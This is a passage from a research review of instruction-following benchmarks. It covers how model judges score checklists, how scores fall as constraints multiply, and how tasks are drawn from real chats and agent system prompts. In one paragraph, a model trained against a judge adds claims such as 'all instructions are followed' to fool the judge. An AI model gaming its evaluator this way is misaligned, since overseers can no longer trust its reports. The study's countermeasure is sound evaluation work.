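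Two annotators judged every response against its checklist, except where a program could, and a third person checked samples. Wen, Niu and colleagues then ranked one response above another only if it met all the requirements the other met and at least one more. A friendly, bulleted water notice would rank above a curt, bulleted one if they were otherwise equal. But a friendly notice without bullet points and a curt one with them would not be ranked against each other, because each meets a requirement the other misses. This avoids deciding which requirement matters more.

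The judges' answers to the checklist questions determined a ranking. Kendall's tau measures how well this ranking matches the human one, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The table also gives each judge's F1 scores for identifying requirements that the response met and requirements that it violated. The first row is for people who had not helped to make the labels.

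| Judge | F1, met | F1, violated | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The stronger judges differ almost entirely in how well they find violations. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 are less than 3 points apart on requirements that the response met, but almost 19 points apart on violations. People also did much worse on violations, so some of the questions must be hard for anyone.

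The judges ranked responses less accurately as the number of constraints grew and when stronger models had written them. Judging may therefore get harder as models improve, because there are fewer obvious failures.

### RubricEval: one question at a time

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language-model judges on 3,486 single checklist items from benchmarks such as InFoBench, ComplexBench, CFBench and AdvancedIF. They started with about 20,700 items and removed those on which four judges agreed when marking whole checklists. The four judges then marked the remaining items one at a time, and the items on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the others, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. Items on which these two agreed became the hard set, and Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

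The reference answers therefore come from models. Two people checked a sample of 160 and agreed with 85% of them. That is good enough to tell strong judges from weak ones but not to measure small differences. The results are for balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on violated requirements, so guessing or always answering "yes" gives 50%:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
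|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not given | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not given | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | 55.7% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, did little better than chance on the hard set. AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, did better but still made many errors. o3 ranked first, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because it was used to help decide the correct answers.

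These RubricEval figures describe a judge's accuracy on disputed items, not on a whole benchmark. Pan and colleagues had removed the items on which all four judges agreed from the start. In a separate check against human labels, unanimous verdicts were correct 96.6% of the time. The disputed items can still determine how models rank when they do equally well on everything else.

### The constraints that judges get wrong most

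Pan and colleagues sorted their items into 13 types. The table gives the accuracy of four judges on some of them:

| Type of requirement | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Staying within a topic | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Completing the task | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Meeting a standard of quality | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
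| Following a format | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Keeping an order | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Using a style or tone | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| All 13 types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Most of the types of requirement GPT-4o did badly on have no clear line between met and unmet. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a response stays in character or is detailed enough. GPT-4o also did badly on requirements with a definite answer, such as putting items in a certain order.

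Judges in IF-RewardBench showed a similar weakness. They did better on numbers and format than on style and "situation" constraints, which require a response to fit a certain background or setting. Style and situation were their worst types, and also the ones where they were furthest behind people. In MCJudgeBench, rewording the prompt or the response changed verdicts about faithfulness, meaning whether the response sticks to the text it was given, more often than other verdicts. Some judges' verdicts about factual accuracy were also unstable.

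The studies disagree about tone and format. Tone was not among RubricEval's weakest types, but style was one of the hardest in IF-RewardBench. This may be partly because models produced RubricEval's labels, while people produced most of IF-RewardBench's. Judges may agree with other models about what sounds friendly more often than they agree with readers. Format may look harder in RubricEval because many simple format items, such as whether a response is a bulleted list, probably never caused a dispute and so were left out of the test.

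Wen, Niu and colleagues found that judges also struggle with Chain and Selection structures, where they first have to work out which part of the response a question applies to. Pan and colleagues found the same.

### How objective is a narrow question?

The argument for checklists is that a question such as "Does the notice have at most 80 words?" leaves much less room for opinion than "How good is this notice?" Several results support it. InFoBench's experts agreed with each other more often when answering questions than when giving ratings. On FollowBench, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on whether a response met all its constraints in 88% of 100 cases, slightly above the 85% agreement among the experts. When GPT-4 gave an overall rating from 0 to 10, agreement was 67%. On ComplexBench, agreement on single questions was 87.8% with the checklist method and 75.2% with an overall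 rating.

The last two comparisons make the ratings look worse than they are. In both, any rating above 5 counted as meeting every requirement, but a judge can reasonably give 6 out of 10 to a response that misses one. IF-RewardBench offers a fairer test because it compares rankings, and its results show that checklists clearly help but leave most of the errors in place. With checklists, the tau was 0.572 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.395 for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the same judges compared whole responses without a checklist, it was 0.513 and 0.288.

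A checklist score is also not an objective metric, since different judges can give the same response different scores. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same CFBench responses by Qwen2.5-7B. The responses met 55% of the requirements according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. Like ToolBench's pass rates, checklist scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

When two models have the same judge, random errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but a tendency to miss violations does not. If a model truly meets a share p of the requirements, and the judge passes a share a of those and catches a share b of the violations, the measured pass rate is

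p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of met requirements and catches 65% of violations. A model that meets 90% of the requirements will score 89%, and one that meets 80% will score 83%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the better model still ranks first. The ranking holds as long as the judge has the same error rates for both models. Judges are worse at ranking stronger models' responses, so the error rates may differ when one model is much better than the other.

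A judge model's individual verdicts are less reliable than averages over many verdicts. This matters for task-level pass rates and for ComplexBench's Chains, where one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole instruction. It also matters to anyone who uses a judge to check a particular document before sending it.

### Making the verdicts more accurate

The easiest way to reduce a model's marking errors is to have programs check countable requirements. In ComplexBench, GPT-4 first finds the relevant part of the response, such as the summary, and a program then counts its words or looks for a keyword. This raised agreement with people on these questions from 82.0% to 95.4%. Only 17% of the questions in the sample were suitable, so overall agreement rose by 2.3 points.

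Asking one question per call can also make a judge more accurate. On a sample from RubricEval, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it answered each question separately and 70.4% when it answered a whole checklist at once. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to overlook something when it answers many questions together. But the real advantage is probably smaller, because RubricEval's design favours separate questions. Its items are ones on which judges disagreed when marking whole checklists, and its reference answers come from marking the items individually. Separate calls also cost more, since a typical system-prompt item in AdvancedIF would need about ten calls instead of one.

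Letting the judge reason before it answers improved accuracy in all three studies. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy on separate questions rose from 75.5% to 82.2%. In IF-RewardBench, turning off reasoning lowered GLM-4.6's tau from 0.422 to 0.284. In MCJudgeBench, reasoning raised the macro-F1 of all four judges tested both ways, but three of them became less consistent over repeated runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 14.1% of constraints with reasoning and 2.9% without it.

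Taking the majority of repeated answers can reduce this instability by removing random errors, but it doesn't correct errors that a judge makes every time. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.422 to 0.484, and more than seven brought no further gain. The smaller Qwen3-32B improved only from 0.285 to 0.296 with five votes.

A majority vote among several judges can be less accurate than the best single judge. On the disputed items that people had labelled for RubricEval, the majority of four judges was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for o3 alone. Having two models review the judges' explanations, and using their verdicts when they agreed, raised accuracy to 85.4%. This method works well for building a test set, where researchers can drop the items on which the two models disagree, but a benchmark needs a verdict on every response.

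Combining separate questions with reasoning also made different judges agree more. In the CFBench experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 25 points to 12 (62% to 74%). That gap is still almost twice Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on AdvancedIF.

Developers can also train a judge on human verdicts. He, Li and colleagues did this with Llama 4 Maverick. They first trained it to imitate annotators' explanations and verdicts, then rewarded it for matching their answers. Its F1 score against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. They then used the trained judge to reward another copy of Llama 4 Maverick for following instructions, which raised that copy's AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1% and its MultiChallenge score from 37.4% to 40.3%.

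Training against a judge rewards a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. In early experiments, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge wrongly passed them. He, Li and colleagues therefore added two questions to every checklist. The first is whether the response is free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the second is whether it is complete, with no unfinished last sentence.

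## Experiments that vary the number of constraints

A benchmark's overall score averages over easy and hard instructions, so it doesn't show how adding one more requirement affects performance. To measure that, researchers have to vary the number of constraints while keeping the rest of the instruction as similar as they can. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) does this in conversations of up to ten turns. Other experiments have put thousands of constraints into a single prompt.

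### How ComplexIF builds a task

The benchmark has two splits. Programs check every constraint in one, and model judges check most of the requirements in the other.

For the program-checked split, a language model strips the output requirements from existing user requests, leaving only the topics. A model playing the user then plans a conversation of four to ten turns about one of these topics. The system draws one to three constraints from IFBench, and a model works them into the user's messages, always putting the first constraint in the opening message. All the constraints continue to apply, but only the final response is scored. The task supplies the earlier replies, which are the same for every model tested.

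In one task, the user asks for a poem about nature and love in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that every sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one. In the final message, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version, so the model has to apply both rules without a reminder. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

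Some randomly drawn constraints are impossible to combine or don't suit the topic. To filter these out, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to eight final responses to each task, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one response meets every constraint. A task can pass this filter even if a strong model usually fails it. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the task has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of staying in. The final split has 1,245 tasks.

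The judged split has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conversations and their checklists, which average 6.8 items, such as whether the response keeps a playful but professional tone. Programs check about a fifth of the items. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B) mark the rest, and the benchmark averages their scores. This split uses the same filter, with Claude Opus 4.6 making all the attempts.

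### Scores on the two splits

These are the results for six of the 14 models, with the average for all 14:

| Model | Program-checked: tasks passed | Program-checked: constraints met | Judged: tasks passed | Judged: items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 61.6% | 72.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 50.5% | 70.9% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 43.9% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
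| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 42.7% | 64.0% | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 38.3% | 71.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 23.7% | 55.4% | 86.6% |
| Average of all 14 | 25.1% | 37.5% | 64.5% | 90.6% |

The models rank similarly on the two splits, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the leaders differ. Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage on the judged split because it wrote the tasks and the filter kept only those it had solved at least once.

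Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges. Replacing one judge with another shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient judge and GPT-5.5 the strictest. Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself about 8 points more than the other two judges gave it on average, the largest such gap for any model. Across all models, the gap averaged about 5 points. But Claude Opus 4.6 came first under all three judges, and every pair of judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

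*ComplexIF* used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only to build and judge the tasks, so it has no scores for OpenAI's commercial models. It also doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.7 or later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The 48.4% is therefore the best result among the models tested, not the limit of what models could do in late 2026.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability q, and its success on one constraint has no bearing on the others. Its chance of meeting all k constraints is then qᵏ. The table compares this prediction with the average results on the program-checked split:

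| Constraints | Tasks | Constraint-level pass rate (q) | Predicted task-level pass rate (qᵏ) | Actual task-level pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 5.3% | 12.5% |

As constraints are added, the task-level rate falls steeply while the constraint-level rate stays roughly flat. *ComplexIF* concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from satisfying several constraints at once. That explains the decline, but much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from the constraints themselves, since models fail two thirds of the tasks that have only one. One requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and only the two Gemini models ever managed it.

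With three constraints, models pass more than twice as many tasks as the formula predicts. Part of the gap comes from averaging over models, because strong models account for most of the tasks in which every constraint is met. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging raises the predictions to about 17% for two constraints and 6% for three. The remaining gap is consistent with *ComplexIF*'s own test, in which every model scored above its prediction, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three.

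The judged split shows the same pattern. At 90.6% per item, a list of 6.8 items would give 0.906^6.8, or about 51%, which is below every model's actual score. Allowing for variation in list length raises the prediction only to about 53%, compared with the average model's score of 64.5%.

Failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model meets 70% of the constraints in half of the tasks and 5% in the other half. It meets 37.5% of constraints overall, but it passes (0.7³ + 0.05³)/2, or 17%, of the tasks with three constraints. *ComplexIF* attributes the clustering to tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. In an analysis of 1,168 program-checked tasks, all 14 models failed 36% of the tasks, and all 14 passed another 4%.

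Constraints also differ in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always succeeded when told to avoid commas but hit a specific character count only 62% of the time. Such differences raise joint success only if the hard constraints appear together in the same tasks. A task with one constraint met 70% of the time and another met 5% of the time has a 3.5% chance of success, compared with 14% if both were met at the average rate of 37.5%.

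A single mistake can also break several constraints. A response with the wrong number of sentences may fail both a rule about the count and a rule about how the sentences begin. An empty response usually fails every constraint, and 1.4% of the responses on the program-checked split were empty. On the judged split, each judge marks every item on a task's list in one call, so a generous reading of the response could affect many items.

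### Does each constraint get harder?

*ComplexIF* finds that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to satisfy. Vasileva (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, after testing 15 models with 1 to 12 constraints per prompt. Programs checked all 36 types of constraint. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs. The essay must avoid the letter "e", use words of at most eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

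The average constraint-level pass rate closely followed the formula

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so each added constraint lowered it by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints it was 41%. GPT-4's results on FollowBench showed a similar decline over five levels.

The filter in *ComplexIF* may have hidden a similar decline. Suppose the model used to test the tasks meets a certain kind of constraint 20% of the time. A task with one such constraint has an 83% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, but a task with three has only a 6% chance. Hard constraints are therefore more likely to pass the filter alone than in groups, and the groups that remain are easier than random ones. This would explain why the constraint-level rate is lowest for tasks with one constraint. The later rebalancing of the tasks also changed the mix.

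Vasileva handled this better by keeping settings such as word limits in the same range at every level and checking that the average difficulty of the constraints didn't change significantly. But at 12 constraints, the system rejected about 98% of random combinations as incompatible, so the remaining ones may not be typical either.

Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response, such as its number of sentences. Yet models met all eight constraints in 5.7% of cases, whereas eight independent constraints, each met 41% of the time, would all be met less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸). Much of this gap probably comes from averaging over 15 models that differ so widely that the average is a poor guide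 to any one of them. GPT-5.5 met every constraint at least half the time when given up to six, while 12 of the 15 models had fallen below half by three constraints.

### More reasoning and more attempts

More reasoning before answering helped every model that *ComplexIF* tested at different reasoning settings. On the program-checked split, turning reasoning on raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 9B by 12 points, to 28.0%, and that of Qwen3.5 27B by about 15 points, to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. But reasoning also made the output much longer, with the Qwen models going from about 700 tokens per response to between 5,300 and 6,100.

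In the main results, the commercial models and GPT-OSS 120B ran with reasoning on, while the other open models ran with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have come second, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash and all the Claude models.

Vasileva asked three models to write a plan before responding, but this had no consistent effect on how many constraints they could handle. Having a model check and revise its own response raised the share of fully correct responses by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude Opus 4.7. Models could handle one or two more constraints when they were given five attempts and only the best one counted.

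### Hundreds of keywords

IFScale tests much longer lists of constraints, but all of one type. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. A program searched the report for each word. The best model included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

Performance fell in three ways. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near perfect until the list reached 150 required words or more, and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. Most reports stayed coherent, but o3's became noticeably worse. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

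Those scores are now out of date. The software company Arize reran the test in May 2026, and its report *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) says that newer models included all 500 words. With a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of 5,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half when given 2,000. Some failures had little to do with keeping track of the list. Claude's safety filter blocked prompts that contained certain combinations of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its entire output allowance on reasoning.

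GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 required words in Arize's test, but its pass rate fell below 50% with seven of Vasileva's constraints. Part of the contrast comes from the metric, since Arize reports the share of individual constraints met. If each word independently had a 99% chance of being included, a report containing all 5,000 would be practically impossible. The type of constraint matters too. A model can include a required word at any point, but to write exactly nine sentences it has to keep count through the whole response. In Vasileva's results, pass rates fell from their initial level twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on individual words.

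The number of instructions a model can follow therefore means little without knowing what kind they are. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tries to solve this by making every constraint alike. The model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words according to a list of rules, such as writing one given word wherever another appears. GPT-4o mini could apply 37 to 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Each rule is a well-defined unit for measuring how much the model has to do, but few users ask for anything like this task.

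### Pairs of constraints and their order

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* uses more practical constraints. It draws up to 20 from a set of 21 and combines them in requests for texts such as marketing emails and internal memos. It measures each constraint's pass rate, how pairs of constraints interact, and whether a constraint's position in the list matters.

The rates for individual instructions differ greatly between models. Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction to organise the text into lists with dashes 99% of the time, while an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 followed it only 7%. Almost every model scored close to 100% on avoiding contradictions and having a clear purpose, but these scores may be too high because half marks from the model judge counted as a pass.

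Some pairs of constraints conflict. Nearly all the models were more likely to miss a readability target when they used the required keywords, probably because the keywords included long or unusual words. Other constraints tended to be met together, such as supporting claims with evidence and reporting a product's features correctly. Vasileva found almost no conflicts between constraints, perhaps because the prompt generator rejected incompatible ones in advance.

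The experiments disagree about order:

| Experiment | Constraints per prompt | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | 1 to 12 | Almost none |
| *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* | 1 to 20 | Earlier constraints did better in Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models; later ones in Claude, Gemini and Mixtral |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | 10 to 500 | Earlier constraints did better, most clearly at 150 to 200 |

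The length of the lists explains part of this. Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found that a keyword's position had almost no effect in short lists. At 150 to 200 keywords, models began to omit some, more often those near the end of the list. Beyond 300, they omitted keywords throughout the list, and the difference between positions shrank.

How *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* measures position could explain some of the rest. Its score for the first position covers lists of every length, but its score for the fifteenth covers only lists with at least 15 constraints. Nearly all the models did worse on such long lists, so later positions would look worse even if order had no effect. This weakens the evidence that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek favour earlier constraints, but strengthens the evidence that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral favour later ones, because they did better on later constraints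 even though those scores came from longer lists.

### Forgetting during a conversation

*ComplexIF* found no sign of models forgetting earlier constraints. The constraint-level pass rate was about the same in four-turn and ten-turn conversations, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final response.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell clearly over 50 turns. Its constraints, such as answering without pronouns, came from real chats, and GPT-OSS 120B judged every response. A response counts as correct only if it meets every constraint in force. The table shows the drop in accuracy from the first turn to the last, both on average over 11 models and for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

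| Constraints in the conversation | Average drop | Best model's drop |
|---|---|---|
| One, stated at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, all stated at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of time, because the first response has to meet one constraint and the last has to meet three. But once all three constraints were in force, accuracy was lower in the conversations in that row than in those that had three from the start. Constraints therefore seem harder to follow when they are added gradually than when they are stated together.

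When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level. So the length of the conversation alone can't explain the decline, since the model could still follow a recent instruction. But after each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start.

Several differences could reconcile these results with those of *ComplexIF*. Its conversations are much shorter, and the earlier replies in them come from a strong model. In the poem task, those replies follow the user's rules and so give the tested model examples to copy. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, including any that broke a constraint. The constraint may also have been missing from some models' input, because Canaverde and colleagues removed the oldest turns when a conversation became too long for a model to process.

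Even a short conversation may lower scores, an effect that comparing four turns with ten can't reveal. Seven open models averaged 39% on IFBench's single-turn prompts but 30% on the one-constraint tasks in *ComplexIF*, which draw on the same list of constraints. The two benchmarks differ in their mix of constraints and topics, so the conversation may not be the only cause of the gap.

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, a benchmark that continues each conversation until the model fails three turns in a row. The user adds, changes and removes constraints, switches topics and returns to earlier ones. On average, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns and met every constraint in 14.1 of them, while Llama 4 Maverick lasted 8.1 turns and met every constraint in 3.9.

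Many conversations ended around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which Jia and colleagues interpret as limits on how much the models can track. The early cluster is partly a product of the rules, since a conversation can't end before its third turn. The later cluster is better evidence of a limit, but it doesn't show whether the models forgot old constraints or had too many to satisfy at once, because the history and the demands both change as the conversation goes on.

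In EvolIF, GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of turns overall but on only 29% of turns that came right after a failure. The 29% figure understates how well it recovers, because every conversation has to end with three failures in a row. GPT-5 might also recover more often if the user corrected it, but EvolIF's simulated user moves on to the next request without pointing out the mistake.

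## Instructions taken from real use

Researchers and language models wrote most benchmark instructions, but CELLO drew partly on a chatbot's logs, and SEQUOR took its constraints from real chats. Two benchmarks from 2025 keep more of the original text. WildIFEval consists of requests people sent to chatbots, and AgentIF uses the system prompts of existing applications.

### How WildIFEval finds constraints

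*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) takes its instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and removed requests that involved code, contained toxic language or were not in English. They then used Llama 3.1 405B to classify whether each remaining request contained constraints, and kept the 10% with the highest probability of a "yes". They used GPT-4o to split each of these requests into a task, any context and a list of constraints.

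Dropping the few requests with more than eight constraints left 7,523 requests and 24,731 constraints. The average is 3.25 per request, about twice as many as in IFEval. However, the requests were selected for having obvious constraints, so this average is a poor guide to how many constraints an ordinary chat request has.

The filter's criterion for a constraint is also debatable. Its prompt gives the model five examples with answers. In these, a request for an app idea inspired by *The Hunger Games*, with "a fun twist", counts as having constraints, but a request for ways to make money from $100, as quickly as possible and with good returns, does not.

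The examples in GPT-4o's prompt show how splitting a request into constraints can change it. One user asks for a blog post that answers eleven questions about toasters, but the prompt's list has only eight constraints because it merges some questions. Another user wants a 150-word paragraph about a skin disease, which the list changes to "around 150 words". A third says it would be cool if a rap had a catchy chorus. In the list, the song "may have" one, so a rap without a chorus would arguably pass.

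### What users ask for

Lior and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to sort the constraints into eight types. The last column of the table shows how well each type would suit a benchmark such as IFEval.

| Type | Typical requirement | Can a short program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Explain how a disease is inherited | Only if it names exact words |
| Focus or emphasis | Give one topic priority over others | No |
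| Style and tone | Keep the tone informal | Rarely |
| Persona and role | Answer as a certain character or expert | No |
| Quality | Be clear, coherent and accurate | No |
| Editing | Change part of a text and preserve the rest | Sometimes |
| Format and structure | Use bullet points or a table | Usually |
| Length | Write a script of 300 words | Yes |

The first two types were the most common and editing was the rarest, so users most often specify content, which a program can seldom check beyond searching for a word. IFEval has separate groups of constraints for letter case, punctuation and closing phrases, all of which would count as format in this classification. Descriptions of IFEval can hide this difference. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on the risks of advanced models, lists "style requirements" among IFEval's constraints, but its example, writing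 in JSON, is a format requirement.

Responses to companies' requests may be easier to check with programs, since software often has to read the output. However, most of the company requests sampled for *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* didn't yield usable checks.

Users do care about some constraints that programs can check well. Lior and colleagues found that the majority of cases that most models failed involved length, particularly exact numbers of words or syllables. CELLO has no rule for exact word counts, though users evidently ask for them.

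### WildIFEval's scores

DeepSeek-V3 also judges the responses, answering one yes-or-no question per constraint. It ranked first of the 14 models tested, meeting every constraint in somewhat over 70% of requests. Three other judges, including GPT-4o, also ranked it first on a sample of 500 requests, so bias toward its own responses probably doesn't explain its ranking.

On WildIFEval, all the models had trouble with length and, less so, with format, but they tended to do well on focus and emphasis. Part of this difference may come from the judge, which can more easily overlook a topic that gets slightly too little attention than a script that is 40 words short. The judge can also miscount, because WildIFEval, unlike ComplexBench, doesn't use programs to count.

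As the number of constraints rose, the task-level pass rate fell, while the constraint-level pass rate stayed about the same. *ComplexIF* found the same pattern. Lior and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from meeting several constraints at once. But users chose how many constraints to write, and those who wrote seven may have wanted different things from those who wrote two. Some of the longest lists came from attempts to trick a model into producing forbidden content. The steady constraint-level rate therefore doesn't show that an added constraint leaves the others unaffected, and Vasileva found in a more controlled experiment that it does affect them.

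WildIFEval ranks models in a similar order to IFEval and to the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA, with rank correlations above 0.82. Lior and colleagues present this as support for their scoring. But the models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones on almost any test, so agreement with MMLU is weak evidence that a score measures instruction following in particular.

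### Whose requests these are

Requests from real users aren't necessarily typical. People go to Chatbot Arena partly to test models, and they have little reason to paste a confidential contract into a public website. LMSYS-Chat-1M also dates from 2023, when people were writing for much weaker models. WildIFEval uses only first messages, so it leaves out anything a user added after seeing a reply, such as "make it shorter".

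Selecting for difficulty makes a sample even less typical. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,024 challenging tasks chosen from over a million logged conversations. Advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo grade the responses using checklists. The benchmark measures how models handle hard requests from real users, but not how often users make such requests.

### AgentIF's long system prompts

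An application's system prompt can run to thousands of words. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected the system prompts of 50 agents. Forty came from GitHub, including those of the programming assistant Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. The other ten came from business applications with about 200 daily users in total.

The user queries in AgentIF are less authentic than its agents. The collected agents came without queries, which avoided leaking private data, so GPT-4o wrote about 20 for each agent. The researchers removed near-duplicates, and annotators rewrote the remaining queries to resemble real cases. Each of the 707 instructions combines a system prompt with one of these queries.

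AgentIF's instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Qi and colleagues put IFEval's averages at 36 words and 1.5 constraints. CELLO's longest tasks have instructions about as long as AgentIF's, but only about three scoring criteria each. AgentIF therefore comes much closer to the long instructions with many constraints that He and colleagues found missing in 2023.

Qi and colleagues classify each constraint by its subject (format, meaning or the use of tools) and by how the prompt presents it:

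- A plain constraint always applies, such as "Answer in Chinese".
- A conditional constraint applies only in some cases, such as including a certain keyword if the output exceeds 100 words.
- An example constraint is implicit in a sample response, such as one written in JSON.

About a quarter of the instructions also contain "meta constraints", which govern other constraints. A meta constraint may tell the model which of several constraints to follow, add detail to one or set priorities between them. Models generally did worst when they had to select one constraint from several.

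### Code, a judge or both

For each constraint, GPT-4o chose one of three checking methods and wrote the check, which people then reviewed. Code checks simple properties such as a keyword. A model judge, also GPT-4o, answers a yes-or-no question about properties such as tone. The hybrid method works like ComplexBench's. The judge finds a part of the response, such as an abstract, and code counts its words. The scorer leaves a conditional constraint out of the score if its condition doesn't apply.

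AgentIF checks what the model writes, including its tool calls, whereas AgentBench carries out the model's actions and checks the result. A model can therefore name the right tool and parameters in AgentIF without showing that it could complete the task.

These are the results for seven of the 15 models, as percentages of constraints met. The last column is the task-level pass rate.

| Model | Example | Plain | Conditional | Format | Meaning | Tool | All constraints | Tasks passed |
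|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 80.8 | 59.8 | 37.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 43.2 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 58.0 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 26.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.7 | 57.5 | 35.6 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 43.2 | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.0 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2 | 57.3 | 36.9 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 53.5 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 43.5 | 53.6 | 19.9 |
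| Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 46.8 | 11.5 |

No model followed more than 27.2% of the instructions perfectly. Conditional and tool constraints were the hardest, and models did best when they had an example to imitate.

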